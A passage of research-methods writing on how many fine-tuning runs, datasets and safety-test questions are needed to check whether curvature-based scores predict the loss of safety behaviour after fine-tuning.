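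Seven datasets are too few to measure how well a score predicts safety damage. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for an observed correlation of 0.8 between a score and the damage.

| Independent runs | Range of plausible correlations |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Showing that one score predicts damage better than another is harder. If a curvature score has a true correlation of 0.8 with the damage and the squared length of the weight change has one of 0.6, a test needs about 100 fine-tuning runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer runs are enough if the two scores' errors are positively correlated.

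The runs should use different datasets, since five random seeds on one dataset are weak evidence about another. Researchers should also hold out at least one whole model and include both LoRA and full fine-tuning, because the Overlap Score behaved very differently on them. They should fix every choice, such as which layers to include and how many prompts to use, before seeing the held-out results.

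A hundred runs are feasible at this scale. Guo and colleagues' runs on 100 examples take only 25 training steps each, so 100 of them would take 2,500 steps. The safety test also needs enough questions. When Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules using 24 questions, some runs appeared 10 to 19 points safer than runs with higher training loss. With 200 or more questions, the largest such difference was about 4 points.

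Researchers should also measure the KL divergence on the same harmful prompts for each run. If the score predicts the divergence but not the attack success rate, the error is in inferring behavior from loss. If it doesn't predict the divergence either, the curvature matrix is wrong or the weights have moved too far.
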